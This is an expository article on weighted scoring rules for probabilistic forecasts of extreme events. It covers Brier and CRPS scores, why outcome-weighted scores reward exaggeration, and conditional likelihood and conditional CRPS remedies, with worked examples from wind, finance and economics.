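# Weighted scoring rules for probabilistic forecasts of extreme events

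## How probability forecasts are scored

A weighted scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts and gives some outcomes more importance than others. Forecasters in meteorology, finance and economics often assign a probability to every possible outcome instead of giving a single best guess. Weighting is useful because the people who use these forecasts may care much more about a gale, a flood or a heavy loss than about an ordinary day. Weighted scoring rules build on an older theory of unweighted scores, which began in weather forecasting in 1950 and has since spread through statistics and economics.

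### Forecasts as distributions

Suppose a weather service has to forecast tomorrow's peak wind speed at a harbour. It could forecast a single speed, such as 16 metres per second (m/s), or give a probability forecast, which assigns probabilities to all possible speeds. Such a forecast is a *predictive distribution*, and two functions describe it. The distribution function F gives, for each speed z, the probability that the peak will be at most z. If F(16) = 0.9, the *exceedance probability* of the 16 m/s threshold, meaning the probability of a peak above it, is 1 − F(16), or 10%. The density f is the slope of F, and the area under f between two speeds is the probability of a peak between them.

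Some forecasts have no density. For example, a rainfall forecast usually assigns a positive probability to exactly zero rain. Weather centres also tend to deliver an *ensemble*, a set of simulated outcomes from repeated runs of a model. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, treat the ensemble as a distribution in which every member has the same probability.

Once the next day's peak wind speed y is known, the forecast F can be graded with a *scoring rule*, a function S(F, y) that returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat this number as a reward, so higher is better. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, most later work treats it as a penalty, so lower is better. Changing the sign of a formula converts it from one convention to the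 other.

### Honesty and the Brier score

The simplest case is a yes-or-no event, such as rain. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were "playing the system", finding it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score they could not game. In its modern form, the *Brier score* is (α − y)², where α is the forecast probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

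Why does this work? Say the forecaster believes the probability is β but states α. The penalty is (1 − α)² with probability β and α² otherwise, so the expected penalty is

β(1 − α)² + (1 − β)α²
= (α − β)² + β(1 − β).

The last term does not depend on the forecast. Stating α when the true probability is β therefore adds (α − β)² to the expected penalty, so the forecaster minimizes the penalty only by stating β.

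Brier's worked example lists ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.42, and always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.44. Brier added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so these scores are double the modern ones. On the modern scale, they differ by 0.01, which is (0.3 − 0.2)². The actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19 on Brier's scale.

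Scoring a forecast by the plain distance |α − y| instead of its square can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs, though it looks just as reasonable. A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance of rain and reports 20% expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Reporting 0% lowers the expected penalty to 0.2. Anyone who thinks the chance of rain is below 50% does best by reporting 0%. For a yes-or-no event, this score is equivalent to the "linear score", which Gneiting and Raftery give as an example of an intuitive rule that encourages dishonesty.

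The general condition is as follows. A scoring rule is *proper* if, for every distribution G that the forecaster might believe, stating G gives the lowest expected score:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every forecast F, where Y follows G.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every forecast other than the true distribution scores strictly worse on average. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state the condition clearly, in 1956.

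A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can fail to separate a wrong forecast from the true distribution. For example, a rule that gives every forecast a zero is proper, because no forecaster can gain by misreporting their beliefs, but it is useless. The squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the forecast is also proper, but any forecast with the right mean scores as well on average as the true distribution, however wrong it is about the chance of a storm.

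Propriety also has an interpretation that doesn't depend on the forecaster's motives. If G is the distribution that generates the outcomes, the inequality guarantees that no competitor can score better than a forecaster who states G, on average and in the long run. People therefore compare forecasting systems, including software, by averaging a proper score over many days.

### Scores for a whole distribution

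For a quantity like wind speed the forecast is a whole curve, and two scores dominate. The *logarithmic score* is −log f(y), minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no event it becomes −log α if the event happens and −log(1 − α) if it does not. If the truth has density g, the expected cost of stating f instead is

∫ g(z) log( g(z) / f(z) ) dz,

a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two densities agree, so the logarithmic score is strictly proper. Statisticians use the same score whenever they fit a model by maximum likelihood, since minimising the sum of −log f(y) over the data is the same as maximising the likelihood.

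The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if the outcome falls where the forecast density was zero. It also ignores everything in the forecast except the density at the outcome y. If the wind peaks at 18 m/s, a forecast that put most of its probability between 15 and 17 gets the same score as one that put most of it between 3 and 5, as long as both had the same small density at 18. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery call this view "subject to debate" and point to atmospheric scientists who wanted credit for near misses.

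The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, gives that credit. Its construction goes back to Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, a research report whose published successor appeared in 1976 as *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. Their argument starts from the yes-or-no case. Pick any threshold z and look only at the event "the outcome is at most z". The forecast gives it probability F(z), and the Brier score can grade that probability. A forecaster who doesn't know which threshold the examiner will pick should be honest about all of them. The grade would still depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of z, though, so Matheson and Winkler removed the choice by adding up the scores over every threshold:

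CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz.

The symbol 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. An honest F(z) gives the lowest expected penalty at each threshold, so an honest forecast also gives the lowest expected total. If the true distribution is G, stating F instead raises the expected penalty by the integral of (F(z) − G(z))² over all z, which is the Brier score result integrated over every threshold. The CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean.

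A second formula gives the same number:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. On its own it would be a bad score, because a forecaster could lower it by dropping all uncertainty and putting everything on the median. The second term repays a forecast for its own spread by exactly the amount needed to remove that temptation.

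A small ensemble is enough to check that the two formulas agree. Let three model runs give peak winds of 12, 15 and 21 m/s, and let the wind then peak at 18. The distances to the outcome are 6, 3 and 3, so the first term is 4. The distances between members are 3, 6 and 9. Each pair counts twice among the nine ordered pairs, which makes the average 36/9 = 4, and half of that is 2. The CRPS is 4 − 2 = 2. The integral takes three steps:

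| Threshold z (m/s) | F(z) | 1{y ≤ z} | Squared difference | Times the width of 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 15 to 18 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 18 to 21 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

Outside these ranges the forecast and the outcome agree, so they add nothing to the total, which is again 2. The middle row also contains an ordinary Brier score. The ensemble gave a probability of 1/3 to a peak above 16 m/s, and the peak did exceed 16 m/s, so the score is (1/3 − 1)² = 4/9.

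The score of 2 is in metres per second because the CRPS has the same units as the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery point out that when a forecast gives a single value, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. A single-value forecast of 16 m/s would also have scored 2. The CRPS can therefore score deterministic and probabilistic forecasts on the same scale, which probably explains some of its popularity with meteorologists.

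Three of the nine ordered pairs match a member with itself and contribute a distance of zero, so the formula understates the spread of the distribution behind the ensemble. A "fair" version, which Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also give, averages over only the six pairs of different members. This lowers the score in the example from 2 to 1, but the difference between the two versions shrinks quickly as the ensemble grows.

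Strict propriety applies to expected scores, and averages over a finite sample can differ from them. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew 1,000 outcomes from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve common in the study of maxima, and scored five forecasters, one of whom forecast the true distribution. That forecaster came third on the CRPS, while the logarithmic score ranked all five correctly. With a million outcomes, the scores gave the same ranking, and the true distribution and a fitted Gumbel had the lowest penalties.

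When none of the competing forecasts is exactly right, two proper scores can rank them differently even with infinite data. Waghmare and Ziegel consider this unavoidable, so whoever picks the score decides which kinds of error matter more.

### When one region matters more

Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*, collect cases in which the user already knows which errors matter. In the first, a bank's risk managers need to know how large its losses could be on bad days. They summarise this with figures such as the value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed only with some small probability. All of these figures come from the lower tail of the forecast for profits and losses. About a tenth of the daily log-returns on Deutsche Bank shares from 2009 to 2016 were below −3% (a log-return is roughly the percentage change in price), and the forecast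 below that level is what matters for risk management. Scoring the tail of the distribution instead of one particular risk figure also means that the ranking of forecasters does not depend on which figure the bank later adopts.

Inflation can be too low or too high. The Bank of England aims for 2%, and it must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer if inflation falls below 1% or rises above 3%. Someone worried about missed targets would focus on values outside that range and care less about how well the forecast distinguishes 1.9% from 2.1%.

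For wind, Holzmann and Klar set their threshold at the 98th percentile of past wind speeds, or 16 m/s, following work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In *Statistical evaluation of ECMWF extreme wind forecasts* (2014), the centre's Haiden, Magnusson and Richardson compare such a percentile with a fixed speed. A fixed speed may be more informative about damage, but a percentile makes the number of events comparable between regions and seasons. Storm Éowyn, which reached Ireland on 24 January 2025, shows why such forecasts matter. In *Forecasts for Storm Éowyn*, Magnusson, Duffy and Creagh report a ten-minute mean wind of 39.4 m/s, a record for Ireland according to preliminary figures, and 768,000 customers without power in the Republic.

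The last case is ground-level ozone. The European Union's target is a highest daily eight-hour average of 120 µg/m³, which should not be exceeded on more than 25 days a year. Holzmann and Klar add that the size of the excess also matters for health. A Brier score for whether ozone exceeds 120 µg/m³ would miss this, since it treats 121 and 200 alike. The user needs a score that also evaluates the shape of the forecast distribution above 120 µg/m³.

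A *weight function* w expresses such preferences by giving each possible outcome z an importance w(z) of zero or more. The outcomes with positive weight form the *region of interest*. The most common choice is a weight of 1 above a threshold r and 0 elsewhere. For the inflation example, the weight would be 1 below 1% and above 3%, and 0 in between. Weights can also be smooth. *Weighted scoring rules*, a page in the documentation of the scoringrules software package, lists a normal distribution function that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold. The region of interest is then the whole line, and the weight only shifts the emphasis. According to the same page, there is little general guidance on which weight to choose. The threshold is often a high quantile of past outcomes or an official warning level.

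If one of the competing forecasts were exactly right, any strictly proper score would favour it in the long run, so weights would not be needed to identify it. Holzmann and Klar argue that weights are useful because forecasts are usually somewhat wrong. For a harbour master who only has to plan for gales, a forecast that is good in gales but poor on calm days is as useful as one that is good everywhere. An unweighted score would penalise it for its errors on calm days. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, makes the related point that a weighted and an unweighted score can both be proper, and so both give the true distribution the best expected score, yet rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders.

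A weighted score has to concentrate on extremes such as gales, losses or bad air while ensuring that a forecaster who wants the lowest penalty still does best by stating what they believe. Multiplying each day's score by a weight that depends on the outcome, w(y)S(F, y), makes the score improper, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of the extreme. Matheson and Winkler suggested in 1973 that an examiner could count some thresholds more heavily than others, which puts the weight on thresholds rather than on the outcome.

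## Why scoring only the extreme cases rewards exaggeration

The public tends to judge forecasters after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) lists press headlines from 2007 to 2015 that celebrate people who predicted the financial crisis, or fault the US National Weather Service over its storm surge warnings for Hurricane Sandy. Another case it lists followed an earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. Prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced each of them to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had been reduced to two years.

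Averaging an ordinary score over only the days when something extreme happened favors forecasters who predict calamity every day. They do well on the extreme days, and their false alarms fall on quiet days, which aren't scored. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, in which honest forecasters look bad and have to exaggerate to look good. In a work published in 1713, the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli observed that even a very foolish prediction can win praise if a rare event happens to follow, and cited an epigram from 1607 that made the same point.

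### The best reply to a weighted score

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 5% chance of a gale tomorrow and states a probability α. If an examiner applies the Brier score only on gale days, the expected penalty is 0.05 × (1 − α)². Stating 100% reduces the penalty to zero, and would do so even if the forecaster believed the chance was 1% or 60%.

Milder weights also distort the forecast. Suppose calm days count once and gale days count ten times. The expected penalty is then

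10 × 0.05 × (1 − α)² + 0.95 × α²,

which is lowest at α = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. A forecaster who believes 5% should therefore say 34%.

The general result takes two lines of algebra. Let g be the density that the forecaster believes, S a proper scoring rule and w the weight function. The expected weighted score of a forecast F is

E[ w(Y) S(F, Y) ] = ∫ S(F, y) w(y) g(y) dy.

Now let c = ∫ w(z) g(z) dz, which is the average weight the forecaster expects, and divide w(y)g(y) by it. The result is a new density,

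g_w(y) = w(y) g(y) / c,

the *weighted distribution*: the original density multiplied by the weight and rescaled so that it totals one. Substituting it gives

E[ w(Y) S(F, Y) ] = c ∫ S(F, y) g_w(y) dy.

The integral on the right is the expected unweighted score of F if outcomes follow g_w instead of g. Because S is proper, that integral is lowest when F is the weighted distribution, and c does not depend on the forecast. A forecaster who believes g therefore does best by reporting g_w. If S is strictly proper, g_w is the only optimal report, so reporting g is optimal only when the weight is the same for every outcome the forecaster considers possible. Gneiting and Ranjan published this result in 2011. It also holds for forecasts without a density, as noted in scoringrules.

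The proof that the weighted score is improper relies on S being proper. A proper score leads forecasters to report the distribution of the outcomes being scored, and weighting changes that distribution.

When the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 elsewhere, g_w is the forecast conditional on exceeding the threshold, so it gives the extreme event a probability of 100%. A harbour master who received such forecasts would read every evening that a gale was certain. He or she might still learn how strong a gale would be if it came, but not how likely one was.

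Giving quiet days a weight of zero ranks forecasters in the same order as deleting those days from the test set. Suppose there are 1,000 days and 20 of them have gales. The weighted scores are zero on the other 980 days, so their average over all 1,000 is 0.02 times the average over the 20 gale days. That factor depends only on the weather, so it is the same for every forecaster and doesn't change the ranking. The impropriety result therefore covers both procedures.

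### The weighted logarithmic score

Econometricians ran into this problem with a score that they had designed for the purpose. Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, proposed a test that compares two density forecasts by a weighted average of their logarithmic scores. With losses as the convention, the score is

−w(y) log f(y).

A risk manager who cares about heavy losses might set w to 1 for returns below some level r and 0 above it. According to Holzmann and Klar, both Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) and Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) pointed out that the resulting score is improper.

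An earlier version of the second paper, Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, shows the problem with an example. Suppose that returns follow a standard normal distribution. One forecaster states that distribution, and a rival states a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance. The t distribution has fatter tails, and its density is higher than the normal density everywhere below about −2.5. If the threshold r is below that point, the rival's density is higher at every return that is scored. At a return of −3, for example, the normal density is 0.0044 and the t density is 0.0077, so the logarithmic scores are 5.42 and 4.87, where lower is better. The true distribution therefore never scores better than the rival, and it scores worse whenever at least one return falls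 below r.

Diks and colleagues checked this on 10,000 simulated series, each with 2,000 draws from the standard normal distribution. With the threshold at −2.5, the weighted score favoured the t distribution in almost every series. More data would not have helped, because the t distribution also has the lower (better) expected score, even though it gives draws below −2.5 a probability of about 1.2% and the true probability is 0.6%.

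Their diagnosis starts from the reason why the ordinary logarithmic score works. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1. If p is the true density and f the forecast, then

E[ log( f(Y)/p(Y) ) ] ≤ E[ f(Y)/p(Y) ] − 1 = ∫ f(y) dy − 1 = 0,

so no forecast can beat the truth on average. The last step needs the forecast density to total one. Under this constraint, a forecaster who adds density in the tail has to remove it from the centre, and pays for that on ordinary days. Now count only outcomes in a region A. The same inequality gives an upper bound of F(A) − P(A), the forecast probability of the region minus its true probability. For anyone who overstates the probability of the region, that bound is above zero, and the guarantee is gone.

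### Three forecasters in a simulation

Lerch and colleagues built a simulation in which the best possible forecast is known. Each day has a signal μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The signal might represent everything a forecaster can learn from weather maps in advance. The outcome Y is the signal plus noise with variance 2/3, so over many days Y follows a standard normal distribution.

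The "perfect" forecaster sees μ and states the correct distribution, a normal curve centred on μ with variance 2/3. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run record and states the standard normal distribution every day. The "extremist" also sees μ but deliberately adds 2.5 to it. On average, the extremist gives a probability of about 80% to an outcome above 1.64, an event that happens on 5% of days. The average scores over 10,000 days were as follows:

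| Forecaster | CRPS, all days | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 | Logarithmic score, all days | Logarithmic score, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist ranks last by a wide margin over all days, but first on both scores when only the extreme days are counted. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS), a proper score that weights thresholds instead of outcomes, ranks the extremist last again, with 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster.

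The perfect forecaster does so badly on the extreme days because only a third of the variance comes from the signal. When the outcome is y, the signal was on average y/3, and noise supplied the rest. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06, so on those days the perfect forecast is centred near 0.69, about 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecast is centred near 3.19, only about 1.1 too high. The perfect forecaster made no mistake, because most of the extreme days combined a moderate signal with a large upward push from noise that nobody could have foreseen.

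The extremist beats the perfect forecast on extreme days only when predictability is weak. If σ² is the share of the variance that is noise, the perfect forecast is too low on those days by 2.06σ² on average, and the extremist's is too high by 2.5 − 2.06σ². The extremist has the lower mean squared error when σ² is above about 0.61. When the signal is strong, with σ² = 0.1, the perfect forecast misses by about 0.2 on average and the extremist's by about 2.3. Lerch and colleagues found the same pattern for the CRPS and the logarithmic score, with the extremist ahead only once the noise was large enough. They conclude that the dilemma arises in systems with moderate or low predictability, and suggest macroeconomics and seismology as examples.

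That conclusion applies to an exaggeration as crude as adding 2.5 every day. Adding 2.06σ² instead would remove the average shortfall on extreme days at any noise level, so some exaggeration improves the restricted score whenever the signal is imperfect. The best constant shift grows as the outcome becomes less predictable. It is only about 0.2 at σ² = 0.1, which would hardly mislead anyone, but almost 1.4 at σ² = 2/3, which is more than a full standard deviation of the outcome.

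The same reversal occurs when forecasters give a single number. When each forecast was the centre of the forecaster's distribution, the perfect forecaster's average absolute error over all days was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On outcomes above 1.64, the perfect forecaster's error was 1.35 and the extremist's was only 1.16. Lerch and colleagues saw "no obvious way" to repair the evaluation of such point forecasts. Holzmann and Klar point out one obstacle, which is that a forecaster's mean alone is not enough to work out what the forecaster expects above the threshold. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes scores to fill this gap, under which forecasters still do best by honestly reporting the requested figure, such as the mean.

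### US growth and inflation

A restricted score can mislead even when nobody exaggerates on purpose. Lerch and colleagues also compared four statistical models that forecast quarterly US economic growth and inflation from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 2011. The simplest, an autoregressive model (AR), predicts growth from growth in the previous two quarters and keeps the typical size of economic shocks constant. In AR-TVP-SV, both the coefficients and the size of the shocks can drift over time. VAR and VAR-TVP-SV are the corresponding models that forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together.

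For growth, they defined extreme quarters as those with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total. These are the results for forecasts of the current quarter:

| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, growth below 0.1% | twCRPS, weight on growth up to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| AR-TVP-SV | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| VAR | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 |
| VAR-TVP-SV | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 |

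AR-TVP-SV scores clearly better than AR over all quarters, but slightly worse when only quarters with low growth are scored. It is better again under the twCRPS, which also emphasises low growth but uses every quarter.

A gap of 0.005 over about eleven quarters would mean little by itself, but the other gaps are larger. On the bad quarters, the logarithmic score is 1.626 for AR and 2.016 for AR-TVP-SV. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the CRPS on bad quarters is 0.870 for AR and 0.970 for AR-TVP-SV, although AR-TVP-SV is again better over the whole period. One likely reason is that the models with constant shocks generally gave wider ranges. A wide forecast puts more probability on a slump in every quarter, and a score that counts only slumps does not penalise the excess probability in normal times.

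The results are stranger for inflation, where the extreme quarters are those in which prices rose by more than 0.98%. Over all quarters, VAR had the worst CRPS of the four models for the current quarter, at 0.170, but on the extreme quarters it had the best, at 0.203. All four models also appeared to predict high inflation better a year in advance than in the quarter itself. AR's CRPS on the extreme quarters, for example, was 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter. Having a year's less information is unlikely to have improved the forecasts, and Lerch and colleagues treat the result as another symptom of selecting cases by outcome. Under the twCRPS, AR-TVP-SV is the best model for inflation too, and none of the four does better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

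### Forecasters who called an extreme correctly

Human forecasters show a similar pattern. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a formal model and find it consistent with two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the mechanism, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often. Suppose one quarter in twenty is extreme. Per 100 quarters, a careful forecaster predicts one extreme and is right half the time, while an overreacting forecaster predicts 20 and is right about two of them. If the two types are equally common, four out of five correct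 predictions of extremes come from overreacting forecasters, who also raise 18 false alarms each per 100 quarters.

*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall in the survey data. *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* (Warwick Business School) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. But in the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

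The survey data covered only three years, too short a period to contain many extremes, and one man's ranking is an anecdote. The formal argument and the experiments are stronger support. A 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock gives similar evidence. Lerch and colleagues report that he found political experts who received more media attention tended to make less accurate predictions.

A forecaster with better information than everyone else would also call extremes correctly, so Denrell and Fang's finding does not imply that every correct warning was luck. We can distinguish luck from better information only by looking at the occasions when the forecaster predicted an extreme and none came, and a test set of extreme outcomes leaves those out.

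### Sorting by forecast instead of outcome

Evaluators can select cases without rewarding exaggeration if they select by the forecast and not the outcome. In the simulation, on days when the signal μ is 1, the perfect forecaster gives a 22% probability to an outcome above 1.64, and the outcome exceeds 1.64 on about 22% of those days. The extremist gives a 99% probability on the same days. Grouping the days by each forecaster's stated probability therefore reveals the extremist's exaggeration.

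Lerch and colleagues explain the difference using two ways of splitting the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which Murphy and Winkler introduced in 1987. One way is to look first at how often each forecast occurs, and then at how outcomes vary given the forecast. The second step has a clear standard, which is that the outcomes on all the days with forecast F should follow F. A forecast that meets this standard is called *autocalibrated*, and the perfect forecaster's forecast meets it.

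One can also start with how often each outcome occurs and ask how forecasts vary given the outcome, but there is no comparable standard for this. A forecaster with limited information should often say 20% before a gale, so it would be wrong to require 100%. Requiring forecasts to differ between gale days and calm days is not enough either, because someone who says 10% before every gale and 5% before every calm day separates the two perfectly, yet both numbers are badly wrong.

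Days can also be safely chosen using anything else known before the outcome, such as the season or a reference model's forecast. An honest forecast is still the best strategy on each chosen day, because the choice uses no information that the forecaster could not have taken into account. However, the choice should not depend on the forecasts being graded. If only days with a stated gale probability above 50% count, a forecaster can avoid every penalty by never going above 50%.

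Sorting by forecast selects days that looked dangerous beforehand, which is not what the harbour master or the risk manager asked about. When predictability is weak, many of the worst days did not look dangerous. To emphasise extreme outcomes, Lerch and colleagues recommend keeping every case and using a proper weighted score, although they doubt that this adds much power to statistical tests.

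## Scoring the forecast conditional on the region of interest

Multiplying a proper score by a weight leads forecasters to report the weighted distribution instead of the one they believe. Holzmann and Klar turn this result into a remedy. Forecasters submit their ordinary forecast F, and the evaluator converts every submission to its weighted distribution F_w before scoring it:

S(F, y; w) = w(y) · S(F_w, y).

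The S on the right can be any proper score. If only gales and storms count, for example, the evaluator rescales a forecast of 8% gale and 2% storm to 80% gale and 20% storm. The evaluator does this to every forecast, so forecasters gain nothing by doing it themselves.

### Why honesty is optimal again

Holzmann and Klar's Theorem 1 states that the new score is proper whenever S is. The proof reuses the algebra for simple weighting, with F_w in place of F. For a forecaster who believes the density g and expects an average weight of c, it gives

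E[ w(Y) S(F_w, Y) ] = c ∫ S(F_w, y) g_w(y) dy.

Because S is proper, the integral is lowest when F_w is the distribution with density g_w. A forecaster who honestly submits g achieves this minimum, since the evaluator converts g to g_w.

Other forecasts may do equally well. If S is strictly proper, a forecast f reaches the minimum only if f_w = g_w, which means

w(y) f(y) / ∫ w f = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w g.

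Where the weight is positive, it cancels, so f equals a constant times g. The constant can take any value that keeps f a valid density. Where the weight is zero, both sides are zero, so f can have any shape.

Their Theorem 3(i) extends the result to forecasts without a density, such as rainfall forecasts with a positive probability of zero rain. The only requirement is that the forecast gives the region of interest a positive probability, because the conversion divides by that probability. The outcome can also consist of several quantities, and scoringrules includes conditional versions of two scores for such forecasts.

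### Three kinds of locality

Holzmann and Klar define three properties that describe which errors a weighted score can detect. Suppose tomorrow can be calm, breezy, a gale or a storm, and only gales and storms matter. The table compares the true distribution with three wrong forecasts. The conditional score in the last column is the logarithmic score of the converted forecast on gale and storm days, and zero on other days.

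| Forecast | Calm | Breeze | Gale | Storm | Expected logarithmic score | Expected conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 0.948 | 0.050 |
| Quiet-day error | 30% | 60% | 8% | 2% | 1.156 | 0.050 |
| Overstated risk | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 1.325 | 0.050 |
| Severity error | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0.967 | 0.069 |

A weighted score is *localizing* if two forecasts that agree on the region of interest get the same score whatever the outcome. The truth and the quiet-day error both give 8% to a gale and 2% to a storm, so a localizing score must give them the same score. The ordinary logarithmic score does not. It even ranks the quiet-day error below the severity error, although someone who cares only about gales and storms would prefer the opposite order.

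A score is *proportionally locally proper* if it is localizing, it is proper, and a forecast is optimal under it exactly when the forecast's probabilities on the region are a constant multiple of the true ones. Under such a score, the forecast that overstates the risk is optimal, because its probabilities of 40% and 10% are five times the true 8% and 2%, but the forecast with the severity error is not, because it makes storms as likely as gales. By the proof above, conditional scores built from a strictly proper S are proportionally locally proper.

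A score is *strictly locally proper* if it is localizing and proper, and only forecasts that match the true probabilities on the region are optimal. Such a score would penalise the overstated risk but not the quiet-day error. It is therefore not a special case of a proportionally locally proper score, under which a forecast with the overstated risk is optimal.

### The conditional likelihood score

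Applied to the logarithmic score, the construction gives

−w(y) log f_w(y) = −w(y) log f(y) + w(y) log ∫ w(z) f(z) dz − w(y) log w(y).

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so it can be dropped. This leaves the *conditional likelihood score*, which Diks and colleagues proposed before Holzmann and Klar found the general theorem. Its first term is the improper weighted logarithmic score of Amisano and Giacomini. The second term is the correction, which for a 0/1 weight is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the region. If a forecaster doubles the density everywhere in the region, the first term falls by log 2 and the second rises by log 2, so exaggerating does not improve the score.

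Diks and colleagues derive the conditional likelihood score by splitting each observation into two stages. The first stage reveals only whether the outcome lies in the region, and the second reveals its exact value. The likelihood of the observation is the product of the likelihoods of the two stages. The score uses only the second-stage likelihood, and only for outcomes in the region. Because the score is minus the logarithm of a partial likelihood, no forecast can score better on average than the true distribution.

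This corrects the error in their example of normally distributed returns. With a threshold of −2.5 and a return of −3, the correction lowers the score of the true normal distribution from 5.42 to 0.34 and that of the fat-tailed Student t from 4.87 to 0.42, so the normal distribution now has the better score. The t distribution still scores much better at a return of −4, but returns that low are very rare under the normal distribution. In their simulations, the conditional likelihood score correctly favoured the normal distribution.

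Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, interpret the score through the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The expected loss in score from forecasting f when the true density is g is c times the divergence between the weighted densities g_w and f_w. This loss is zero if g_w and f_w agree, even if f and g differ.

The two-stage argument also covers smooth weights between 0 and 1. Suppose that after each outcome y, the evaluator counts the day with probability w(y) and discards it otherwise. Averaging the score over this random choice gives the general formula, so the evaluator doesn't need to make random draws in practice. A day with a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.3 times as much as it would with a weight of 1.

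Computing ∫ wf can be difficult when the forecast covers many variables. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, avoid the integral by applying their theorem to the Hyvärinen score, which uses only ratios of the density's derivatives to the density. Multiplying the density by a constant leaves these ratios unchanged, so the integral cancels. The weight has to be smooth, which rules out a sharp threshold. The score again does not depend on the total probability that the forecast assigns to the region.

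### The conditional CRPS

For the CRPS and a weight of 1 above a threshold r, the construction gives the *conditional CRPS*:

1{y > r} ∫ ( (F(z) − F(r)) / (1 − F(r)) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz, integrated over z from r upwards.

The factor in front makes the score zero unless the outcome exceeds the threshold r. In the fraction, F(z) − F(r) is the forecast probability of an outcome between r and z, and 1 − F(r) is the forecast probability of an outcome above r. Their ratio is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, given that it exceeds r. The rest is the ordinary CRPS formula.

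Suppose a forecaster expects winds above 20 m/s to follow an exponential distribution with a mean excess of 5 m/s. If the wind exceeds the threshold by x, a formula in Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, gives a score of

x + 10e^(−x/5) − 7.5,

with the sign changed to make it a loss. A wind of 25 m/s has an excess of 5 and scores 1.18. A wind of 20.1 m/s scores 2.40, while a wind of 19.9 m/s scores zero. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, note this jump, which lets a small difference in the observation change the score a lot.

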